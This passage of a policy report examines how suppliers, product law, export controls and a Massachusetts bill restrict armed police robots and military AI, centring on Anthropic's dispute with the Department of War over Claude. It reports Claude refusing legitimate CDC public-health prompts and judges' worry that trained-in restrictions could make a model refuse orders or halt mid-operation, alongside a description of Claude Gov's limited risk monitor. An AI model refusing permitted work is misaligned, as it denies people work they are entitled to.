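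The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group that campaigns against armed police robots, took this as a sign that Skydio would not restrict how any of its customers use their drones. That goes beyond what Bry said, because he was asked about the military, and police drones raise different legal issues. EFF has a stronger case when it says that companies' ethical commitments currently do more than laws to determine whether American police arm drones. Skydio supplies some police forces with fleets of drones, and its customers learned of its position from an interview.

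The Skydio case shows that supplier restrictions can fail before enforcement becomes an issue, because suppliers write the restrictions themselves and can drop them. A police oversight board might have approved a Skydio purchase because it thought the company forbade weapons, an impression the chief executive later disowned. To be safe, the board would have to write a weapons ban into its own policy or into a contract that neither the company nor the police could change alone.

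### Axon's ethics board

Some suppliers have asked outsiders to help set their limits. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board of academics, civil rights advocates and former police officials that advised it on new products. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial.

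On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Its AI ethics board had not reviewed a plan for schools. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

The board could examine a plan before anyone bought the product, when the plan was easiest to change, and Axon told it about a trial that the public might never have heard of. But the board could only advise. Axon's chief executive still decided what to deploy, and when the company went ahead anyway, the members' only remaining leverage was to resign publicly. EFF credits "a large national backlash" with the pause, and the resignations were probably part of it, though nobody knows whether Axon would have stopped without them. The members who resigned could no longer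 see what Axon was planning.

Axon's decision also did not bind other companies. According to EFF, the company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones designed to distract an attacker, crash into them or spray them with irritants. EFF calls the idea unproven and says the demonstrations involve flying drones into stationary mannequins. These drones are purpose-built rather than converted, but the schools' interest suggests that when one supplier declines to build a product, a competitor can find customers for it.

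### Anthropic's two restrictions

The most detailed evidence about limits set by a supplier comes from a dispute over Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Large language models are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks using other programs. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

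In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government without a trial. She wrote that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. Anthropic kept two bans throughout, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

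In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for a new contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

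On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Under the clause, suppliers cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Any further limits come from the department's own rules and lawyers.

Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A new model can replace the old one only if the department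 accepts it, and the department and its cloud providers test it first.

Anthropic knew its customer and had a clear term, but it had almost no way of finding out whether the department was keeping to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the department. Such conversations are not a reliable way to monitor military use. The executive's concern is not on record, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection.

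A breach would have been even harder to prove, because the evidence would probably be in classified records. Anthropic's best remedy might have been to withhold its next model. That could matter to a customer that wants the latest version, but the department could keep running the model it already had.

Giving a supplier more technical control has a drawback, because safeguards strong enough to enforce a contract can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A public health agency studying dangerous diseases may ask questions much like those of someone planning to spread one.

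### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts. He also said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

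The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company that had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

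The customer had penalised the supplier for refusing to change a term, a reversal of the usual direction of enforcement. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The refusal may also have won it customers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced part of an appeals court order citing evidence that Anthropic had benefited financially, including Amodei's remark to staff that people saw the company as "the heroes". Amodei also said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of its customers.

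### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, with three judges |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
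| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Later step | Government's appeal against the March order on hold | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

In California, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements on AI safety were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same without them, but Lin found that it had not shown this. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought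 this was difficult to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was dangerous.

She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them. An answer could have made a difference, because Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and the company had undisputed evidence that it could not do so.

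The designation also failed under Section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly put something harmful in it. Lin held that a company that openly insists on a contract term does neither. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not describe less drastic measures to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the department's negotiator, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

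The ruling did not make the restrictions binding on the government in future contracts. Lin described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. A supplier in Anthropic's position therefore has some protection from punishment for speaking out, but the government can still stop buying from it.

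Anthropic, however, lost the Washington case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war. In September, two of the three judges upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act to mean that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not count as a supply-chain risk,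 as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts were partly concerned with different kinds of restriction. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy concerned the contract and the company's lack of access. The Washington majority also worried about restrictions built into Claude. Training shapes how a model responds, so Claude could refuse an order that nobody at Anthropic knew about, much as the commercial version refused the health agency. Lin answered that the department tests each model on the kinds of task it plans before using it. Testing should catch common refusals but may miss a rare one in a situation the testers did not imagine. The majority's worry therefore has some force, though it would apply to any supplier's model.

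Neither dispute had ended by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full Washington court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 act stands, but the one under Section 3252 does not. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the 2018 act could exclude a supplier from all federal contracts. Section 3252 covers only defence contracts. The Washington ruling concerned the Department of War's use of its power, so it did not revive Trump's order to every other agency.

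### What rival suppliers accepted

Anthropic's restrictions could keep the department from using AI for mass surveillance only if other suppliers had similar restrictions or their models were much worse than Anthropic's. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He also said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

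OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence of how the safeguards worked, because he was describing his main competitor's contract and Lin's judgment does not cover what OpenAI had agreed to. Hegseth's January memorandum is a better guide to what the department was demanding. Any supplier whose contract followed the memorandum had to accept "any lawful use", whatever technical safeguards the contract included.

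Employees do not always share their companies' positions. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts. The briefs could help a court understand the technology, but the staff had no more power over their employers' contracts than Axon's ethics board had over the company's drones.

### Should a supplier limit lawful government use?

Lin described the disagreement in her March 2026 ruling, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Anthropic insisted that a government wanting to use Claude agree not to use it for the two purposes. The department maintained that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

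The department's first argument is about accountability, since voters can elect and remove the president and members of Congress but not Anthropic's executives. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". If a company had that authority, it could block a lawful operation it disapproved of, overruling officials who have more information and will have to answer for the result.

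Another practical worry is that a supplier might object at a bad moment. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic proposed that the department call it in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably see a call to California as a dangerous delay. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer called the company's demands "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lawfare criticised how the government had acted but accepted that Claude raised real questions about a vendor's reliability.

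Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this argument. His think tank supports the administration, and he filed a brief on its side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI staying in the system while reserving control over lawful uses. This objection is stronger when the military depends more on the supplier, because switching to another product takes time that the military may not have in a war.

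Anthropic's strongest reply is that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department had others to choose from. A supplier that states its limits before signing, and helps an unhappy customer go elsewhere, exercises much less power than one that pulls out during an operation. If the government can punish a company for holding out over a contract term, fewer companies will tell it what their products cannot safely do. When it asked for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

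Anthropic's two restrictions also deserve different treatment. The ban on autonomous killing rested mainly on a technical judgement. The company knows a lot about how its model fails, but the department can run its own tests, and better models could remove the objection. Both sides could agree in advance on a test that Claude would have to pass. The ban on mass surveillance rested more on a view about rights. An AI company has no special authority on that question, and no test would settle it. Anthropic argued that requiring surveillance to be "lawful" offers little protection when the law predates the technology. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law but a weaker reason to let a company decide in the meantime, though a company is still entitled not to sell a service it thinks will do harm.

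Robot makers can also forbid uses that the law allows. Texas law can justify some uses of force by armed police robots, but Boston Dynamics' terms would still prohibit a Texas police force from arming a Spot. If it is wrong in principle for a supplier to forbid a lawful use, then both this ban and the 2022 pledge are wrong. But a police chief can buy a different robot, and Boston Dynamics has no part in the chief's decisions during a siege. Those two facts do more to justify the ban than the merits of the company's ethical principles do.

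Bry, Hegseth and EFF all object to letting companies set the rules, but for different reasons. Bry and Hegseth want the government to decide on lawful military uses. EFF, writing about police, wants legislators to forbid armed drones and robots because it does not trust "the good will of companies that make their money selling technology to police departments". The evidence from the robot makers supports EFF's argument better than it supports voluntary restrictions. Boston Dynamics would not say how it handles breaches, Skydio disowned the limits that people thought it had, and Ghost Robotics never claimed to have any, whereas a law could bind the customers of all three.

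## Product and export law when a machine's purpose changes

Product law and export law already apply to robots and AI systems, whatever the supplier's contract says. Under product law, the maker has to show before selling a machine that it is safe for its intended purpose, meaning the use described in the maker's instructions and marketing. Export law covers what leaves a country, and the officials who apply it ask who will receive the machine and what that person will do with it (its end use). Both depend on statements made at the time of sale or shipment, but most conversions into weapons happen later.

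### How a robot gets its CE mark

In the European Union, a ground robot counts as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive in January 2027. It requires a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets legal safety requirements. The maker designs the robot to meet those requirements, writes technical documentation, carries out the assessment and signs a declaration that the robot complies. The maker then attaches the CE mark and keeps the paperwork for at least ten years. If the authorities need the source code to check compliance, the maker has to hand it over.

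For most machines, the maker does the assessment itself. An outside body must take part only for certain riskier categories, such as machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning that changes its own behaviour. A maker can therefore sell an ordinary inspection robot that no one outside the company has examined.

The assessment covers the robot's intended purpose and conditions the maker can reasonably foresee. Videos of armed robot dogs prompted the 2022 pledge, so a maker could hardly claim that arming one was unforeseeable. But safety engineers normally apply this test to accidents and careless handling, and reading it as a duty to design against deliberate attacks would be hard to justify.

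The regulation excludes weapons, as well as machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". It still covers a general-purpose robot when a police force buys it, because the exclusion depends on what the maker designed the robot for. Flying drones are mostly outside the regulation and have their own aviation rules.

### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

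Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. They have to assess the modified machine, declare on their "sole responsibility" that it complies, and keep the documents. The change can be physical or digital, so new software can count. It has to meet three conditions:

- The original maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
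- Dealing with that hazard requires either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An owner who fits a heavy arm that could tip the robot over would probably meet all three conditions. Fitting a rifle plainly creates a new hazard, but it may not meet the third condition. That condition is about protective measures, and no guard can protect the person the rifle is aimed at. Bracing the robot against recoil could count as a stability measure, but a sturdy robot with a light weapon might not need it. A lawyer could also argue that the armed robot has become a weapon and that the regulation no longer covers it. The definition works well for industrial accidents, but it may not cover arming a robot.

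The test is stricter for importers and distributors, which become the manufacturer if they change a product in a way that "might" affect compliance, even if the change is not substantial. A private individual who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use, outside their work, does not become a manufacturer. A hobbyist who arms a robot at home may break criminal law, but would not have to carry out a conformity assessment.

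Some payloads need their own assessment. The regulation covers "interchangeable equipment", a device that an operator attaches to a machine already in service to give it a new function. A company that sells a powered gripper for robots may therefore have to put a CE mark on it. If the payload is a gun, the exclusion for weapons applies instead.

None of these rules applies when only a machine's task changes. Massachusetts police did not modify the robot Spot when they sent it to corner a man in Hyannis, so even under European law nobody would have become its new manufacturer.

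### Protecting safety software

The Machinery Regulation also requires "protection against corruption", where corruption means tampering with or accidental damage to software and data. The maker must identify the software that keeps the machine safe and protect it against both. Connecting another device must not create a dangerous situation. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence when someone changes it, with or without permission. It must also keep a log of versions and interventions for five years after an upload of new safety software, which the authorities can request to check compliance.

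This is close to the compromise described earlier between locks and the right to repair. A maker can get a presumption of compliance with these requirements by certifying the product under an EU cybersecurity scheme.

The requirements protect only software that matters for safety. Adding facial recognition on an attached computer may not change that software, so the log could be complete and accurate without showing that the robot had started looking for people.

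### Changing the purpose of an AI system

The EU's AI Act deals with changes of purpose more directly. It puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, document how the system works and put it through a conformity assessment.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain products or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and border control. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if they change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. They also become the provider if they substantially modify a system that is already high-risk, or put their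 own name on it.

Suppose a company sells software that counts workers in a warehouse, and a police force adapts it to identify suspects from their faces. The police force replaces the company as the provider of the adapted system, which is high-risk, and has to do the assessment. This seems fair, because the police chose the new use and know how they plan to use the results, while the company may know nothing about it.

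The police may need the original provider's help, because they did not build the software. The provider normally has to supply technical documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out these duties and added them to the obligations that carry fines.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage restriction, which earlier looked hard to enforce, therefore has a legal effect even if the original provider never checks on its customers. A police force that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, but has no right to the documents it needs for the assessment. That could stop a careful police force from going ahead, but a less careful one might use the system anyway,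 and the original provider would have little reason to find out.

Deciding whether a machine's purpose has changed requires knowing its original purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system's intended use as the purpose that its provider defines. This works for software with one fixed task, such as reading gas meters. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that the purpose can be harder to discern for general-purpose AI and for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. A general-purpose robot that takes orders in ordinary language raises the same difficulty because its buyers can keep giving it new tasks.

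### Which police robots count as high-risk

Police use does not in itself make an AI system high-risk. Several of the many examples in the draft guidelines describe things that a repurposed robot might do.

| What the robot's AI does | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Compares faces or gaits at a distance with a database of suspects | Yes, as remote biometric identification |
| Follows a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline | No, if it extracts no biometric features |
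| Looks for weapons, armed people or hazards at a crime scene | Generally no, unless it also has biometric capabilities |
| Flags running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Generally no |
| Reads number plates to find a vehicle | Generally no |
| Profiles people during a criminal investigation | Yes |

The difference between the first two rows matters for robots. A robot that follows a man through a building by the colour of his jacket, blocks the door and keeps him there until officers arrive might not be high-risk, but it would be if it first matched his face to a police database. The list mainly covers how systems identify or assess people. It has no separate entry for physically confining someone, although laws on police powers would still apply.

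The European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so having a person at the controls does not change its classification. It can, however, help show that the system does only a minor preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption. Splitting a system into parts does not change its classification either. If a robot's camera, an add-on computer and a separate matching program work together to identify suspects, the Commission's draft treats them as one system. This closes a loophole for robots, which often get new abilities from attached computers.

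The list of high-risk uses is broader for border control. It includes AI intended to "detect, recognise, or identify" people in migration and border control, other than by checking travel documents. A robot that uses AI to spot people in a tunnel could become high-risk when a police force lends it to border guards, even if its hardware and software stay the same. An exemption for minor tasks might still apply, but this is one of the few cases where a change of task alone can trigger obligations under European product law.

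The AI Act also bans some uses of AI. Police may not identify people from their biometric data in real time in public places, except in narrow circumstances such as searching for suspects in certain serious crimes. The ban applies equally to cameras on walls and on robots. Police could still record video with a robot and look for a match later, but the Act would classify that as a high-risk use.

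The guidelines are not yet final or binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. National authorities will probably give them a lot of weight, but a court could disagree with any of the examples.

### Why armies are outside and police are inside

The AI Act does not apply to systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private company, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. An AI system sold for inspecting bridges can therefore fall outside the act when an army starts using it to choose targets. The main legal check is then the army's own weapons review.

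The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses partly because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also cites the special character of defence policy and points to international law. The Act covers policing because the EU already makes law on criminal justice and on how police handle personal data.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under the draft guidelines, a system sold to both police and intelligence services is still high-risk if its police use is on the high-risk list, though the intelligence services have no duties as deployers. The act can also cover an intelligence service's work when it investigates crimes. Member states could still disagree about where policing ends and national security begins, for example when officers watch a protest for signs of terrorism. The legal blog Verfassungsblog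 calls the distinction difficult to interpret and apply, and warns of further legal uncertainty.

### When the rules apply

Much of this law does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's original bans, including most real-time biometric identification by police in public |
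| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as biometrics and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products (originally 2 August 2027); new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus also moved most of the rules on AI safety components in machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. A robot's collision-avoidance AI will come under those requirements, while facial recognition on the same robot will remain under the AI Act. A company that changes both may have to satisfy two sets of rules, each with its own test for when the company becomes responsible.

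A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. For example, a face-matching system sold to a police force in November 2027 could avoid most of the high-risk duties until August 2030. This grace period spares companies from redesigning products already on sale, but it gives buyers a reason to make controversial purchases early.

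### How export controls work

An exporter starts with a control list, which describes goods by their technical features. The EU's list of dual-use goods, in Regulation 2021/821, includes drones that can fly beyond the pilot's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for at least half an hour and cope with strong gusts. It also includes robots built for certain explosive or highly radioactive environments. An ordinary inspection robot would usually fall outside those entries, but a thermal camera fitted to it could still be on the list.

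An exporter needs a licence for any item on the list. Officials look at the destination, the buyer and the planned use, and may ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer names the final user, describes the purpose and usually promises not to divert or resell the item without permission. The statement resembles a supplier's usage restriction, but a government can refuse the licence if it does not believe the buyer.

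Control lists omit many ordinary products that an army could use, so governments add catch-all rules. These require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a forbidden use. The EU's rule on military use requires one only if the destination is under an arms embargo and the authorities have told the exporter about the risk. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision.

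The EU's fairly narrow definition of military use covers building an item into military equipment and using it to make or maintain such equipment. A robot that a foreign army plans to fit with a gun could qualify, but the same robot checking the army's warehouses might not. A separate catch-all covers products that buyers may use for internal repression, provided they are specially designed for covert surveillance through information and communication systems. An exporter could argue that a large robot walking openly down a street does not fit that description.

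American rules reach further in two ways. They can apply when an American product moves from one foreign country to another, so a German owner may need an American licence to resell an American robot abroad. Their definition of a military end user also includes national police and intelligence services. In 2024, the main military end-use rule covered specified goods going to China, Cambodia, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and everything subject to American export rules going to Russia and Belarus. An exporter that knows about the forbidden use can break the rule even if the government has not warned it.

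For small drones, China's export rules matter most because China makes so many of them. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for certain drones, engines, cameras and radio equipment. A year later it dropped a temporary control on some consumer drones but kept a catch-all rule, which bars exporters from shipping any civilian drone, listed or not, if they know or should know that the buyer will use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. On paper this is broader than the EU rule, because it does not depend on an arms embargo. How much it restrains exporters depends on how closely Chinese officials check buyers.

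### Civilian drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how easily civilian drones reach a battlefield. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Nearly a year later, *As War in Ukraine Grinds On, China Helps Refill Russian Drone Supplies* (Mozur, Krolik and Bradsher, New York Times, 2023) reported, using Russian customs data, that China had sent Russia more than $12 million worth of drones and drone parts since the invasion. These included DJI products, because other traders could still buy and ship them despite the company's suspension.

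The figure is limited evidence that rules were broken. The shipments came before China's 2023 controls, so many were probably legal, and customs records do not show which drones soldiers flew. The figure also leaves out drones that people carried across borders or bought through other countries. It does show that a maker's decision to leave a market may have little effect when its products are on sale everywhere else.

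Small drones are also difficult to control because a buyer can order a few at a time, give a plausible civilian purpose and send them on through a third country. An end-use statement for a filming company in Central Asia may look the same whether the company is real or a front. Soldiers also lose drones quickly, so a drone may have been destroyed by the time an investigator traces its serial number to the first buyer.

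In response to resale through third countries, the EU introduced a rule that has applied since March 2024. Companies selling certain sensitive goods to most countries outside the EU must include a ban on re-export to Russia in the contract, with adequate remedies if the buyer breaks it. They must also report any breaches they discover. This goes further than Boston Dynamics' public terms, which name no specific penalty. But the seller still has to find out about the resale, and the buyer may be a shell company that disappears before anyone can sue it.

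### One robot under both kinds of law

Suppose that in 2029, after all the main EU rules have started to apply, a chemical company in Germany buys an American robot to check pipes for leaks. The maker has assessed the robot, put the CE mark on it and stated in its terms that nobody may turn the robot's AI into a high-risk system.

A year later, the chemical company sells the robot to a regional police force, which wants to send it into dangerous buildings. The robot has not changed, and its maker did not design it for police, so it stays under the Machinery Regulation. Selling it to the police does not require a new conformity assessment. If the chemical company does not mention the sale, the maker may not know about it.

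The police then attach a computer with person-tracking software. If the software follows people by their clothing and outline, the draft guidelines suggest that it is not high-risk, and Article 25 does not apply. If it compares faces with a database of wanted people, it is high-risk. A software company that sold the program for this purpose would already be its provider. But if the police adapted an ordinary program themselves, they would become the provider and have to arrange the assessment. Because of its terms, the robot's maker would not have to help them. The police could use live face matching in a public street only if one of the exceptions applied.

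Under the Machinery Regulation, the police would also become the robot's manufacturer if new software created a new physical hazard and they had to add protective devices and alter the safety controls to deal with it. Software that only recognises faces creates no such hazard, but software that makes the robot chase people might, because a 34-kilogram machine could knock someone over.

Finally, the police sell the robot to a national police force outside Europe. The exporter has to check the robot, its camera and its software against the EU's control list. If none is listed, the military catch-all is unlikely to apply, because the buyer is a police force and has said nothing about weapons. The surveillance catch-all might apply if German officials warn that the buyer represses its opponents and accept that the software is designed for covert surveillance. But if the robot is still subject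 to American export rules and the destination is one of the listed countries, the buyer counts as a military end user under American law, and the sale may need a licence from Washington.

The AI Act generally stops applying once the robot and the results it produces are outside the EU. If the foreign police signed an end-use statement, they may break a promise in it by later mounting a gun on the robot. German or American officials would be responding after the robot was already armed. They could refuse to license further sales and might ask to inspect the robot, but they could not enter a foreign police station without permission.

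## Laws against arming robots

A criminal law can bind everyone who handles a robot, including people who buy it second-hand, whereas a supplier's terms bind only its customers. Legislators in several American states have proposed such laws. California's governor vetoed one. In Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based, the House of Representatives passed bill H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a law firm's summary, calls it the "most developed" such bill. The Senate had not voted on it when the formal session ended on 31 July.

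### Two new crimes

The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would create two crimes. The first is knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robotic device equipped with a weapon. The second is knowingly using a robot, armed or unarmed, to threaten a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to physically restrain someone or try to.

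A "robotic device" is a machine that can move or fly and that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both. The definition covers remote-controlled bomb robots, drones and self-steering patrol robots, so an owner could not avoid the ban by changing how autonomous the robot is. It excludes AI systems with no body.

The bill defines a "weapon" as any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". Its examples are firearms, chemical agents or irritants, kinetic impact projectiles (such as rubber bullets), weaponised lasers and explosives. Because incapacitation is enough, the definition includes less-lethal force (force intended to incapacitate without killing). However, it depends on what the device was designed to do, so someone who tapes a kitchen knife to a robot could argue that the knife is not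 a weapon because its maker designed it to prepare food.

The first crime covers new hardware and the second covers some new tasks, but they barely cover new software. An owner who installs facial recognition, or even a program for aiming a gun, would commit neither crime as long as the robot stayed unarmed and restrained nobody.

The second crime is also narrower than it appears. Massachusetts already punishes threats and criminal harassment, so the main addition is the ban on restraint. Harassment requires a malicious pattern of acts against a specific person. Using a robot to patrol a street and enforce a curfew, as Tunisia did, would probably count as neither a threat nor harassment.

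The two crimes carry very different penalties. A first weapons offence carries 18 months to five years in custody, and a judge could not suspend the sentence or reduce it below 18 months. A second offence carries five to seven years, and a fourth 10 to 15. A first offence of threatening, harassing or restraining someone has no minimum sentence, and the maximum is two and a half years and a $1,000 fine. Someone who kept an armed robot but never used it would therefore go to prison, while someone who pinned down a neighbour with an unarmed robot might only be fined.

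The long minimum sentence could deter people from arming robots, but it could also make prosecutors reluctant to bring charges in a sympathetic case. They would have no lesser version of the weapons offence to offer, and the bill would stop courts from shelving a case without a verdict.

### Who would be exempt

The bill completely exempts the Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard, whatever they are doing. If the governor sent the Guard to a protest, neither ban would apply to its robots. The bill does not exempt other federal agencies, such as ICE, but the Constitution limits a state's power to prosecute federal officers for doing their jobs.

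Defence companies would be exempt for work within a Department of Defense contract. For other work they would need a waiver from the state attorney general, who could also grant waivers for education, entertainment, and the testing of technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots. For instance, a film company that wanted a robot with a working flamethrower would have to apply. The bill sets no criteria, time limits or right of appeal for waivers, so the attorney general would write the rules. This would give one elected official a form of deployment authority over private armed robots.

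Police would get a separate exception, which lets them possess or operate a robot carrying a weapon or a disrupter, a device that breaks up a bomb by firing water or a projectile at it. They could do so for three purposes:

- To destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives or suspected explosives.
- To destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
- To develop, test or train for "the uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)".

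The third purpose, training, contains a drafting mistake because it refers to clause (iii), which is the training clause itself. The drafters probably meant clauses (i) and (ii). Read literally, the clause lets police train to destroy property but not to dispose of bombs, which is the main job of these robots. The mistake might do little harm, since a court could correct an obvious error and a disrupter designed to disable bombs may not be a "weapon". The Senate could fix it by changing two numerals.

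The exception also covers only possession and operation, and does not mention the company that sells an armed robot to the police or the officer who fits the weapon. A maker of bomb-disposal equipment would need a defence contract, a waiver or a good argument that its product is not a weapon.

### Warrants, reports and lawsuits

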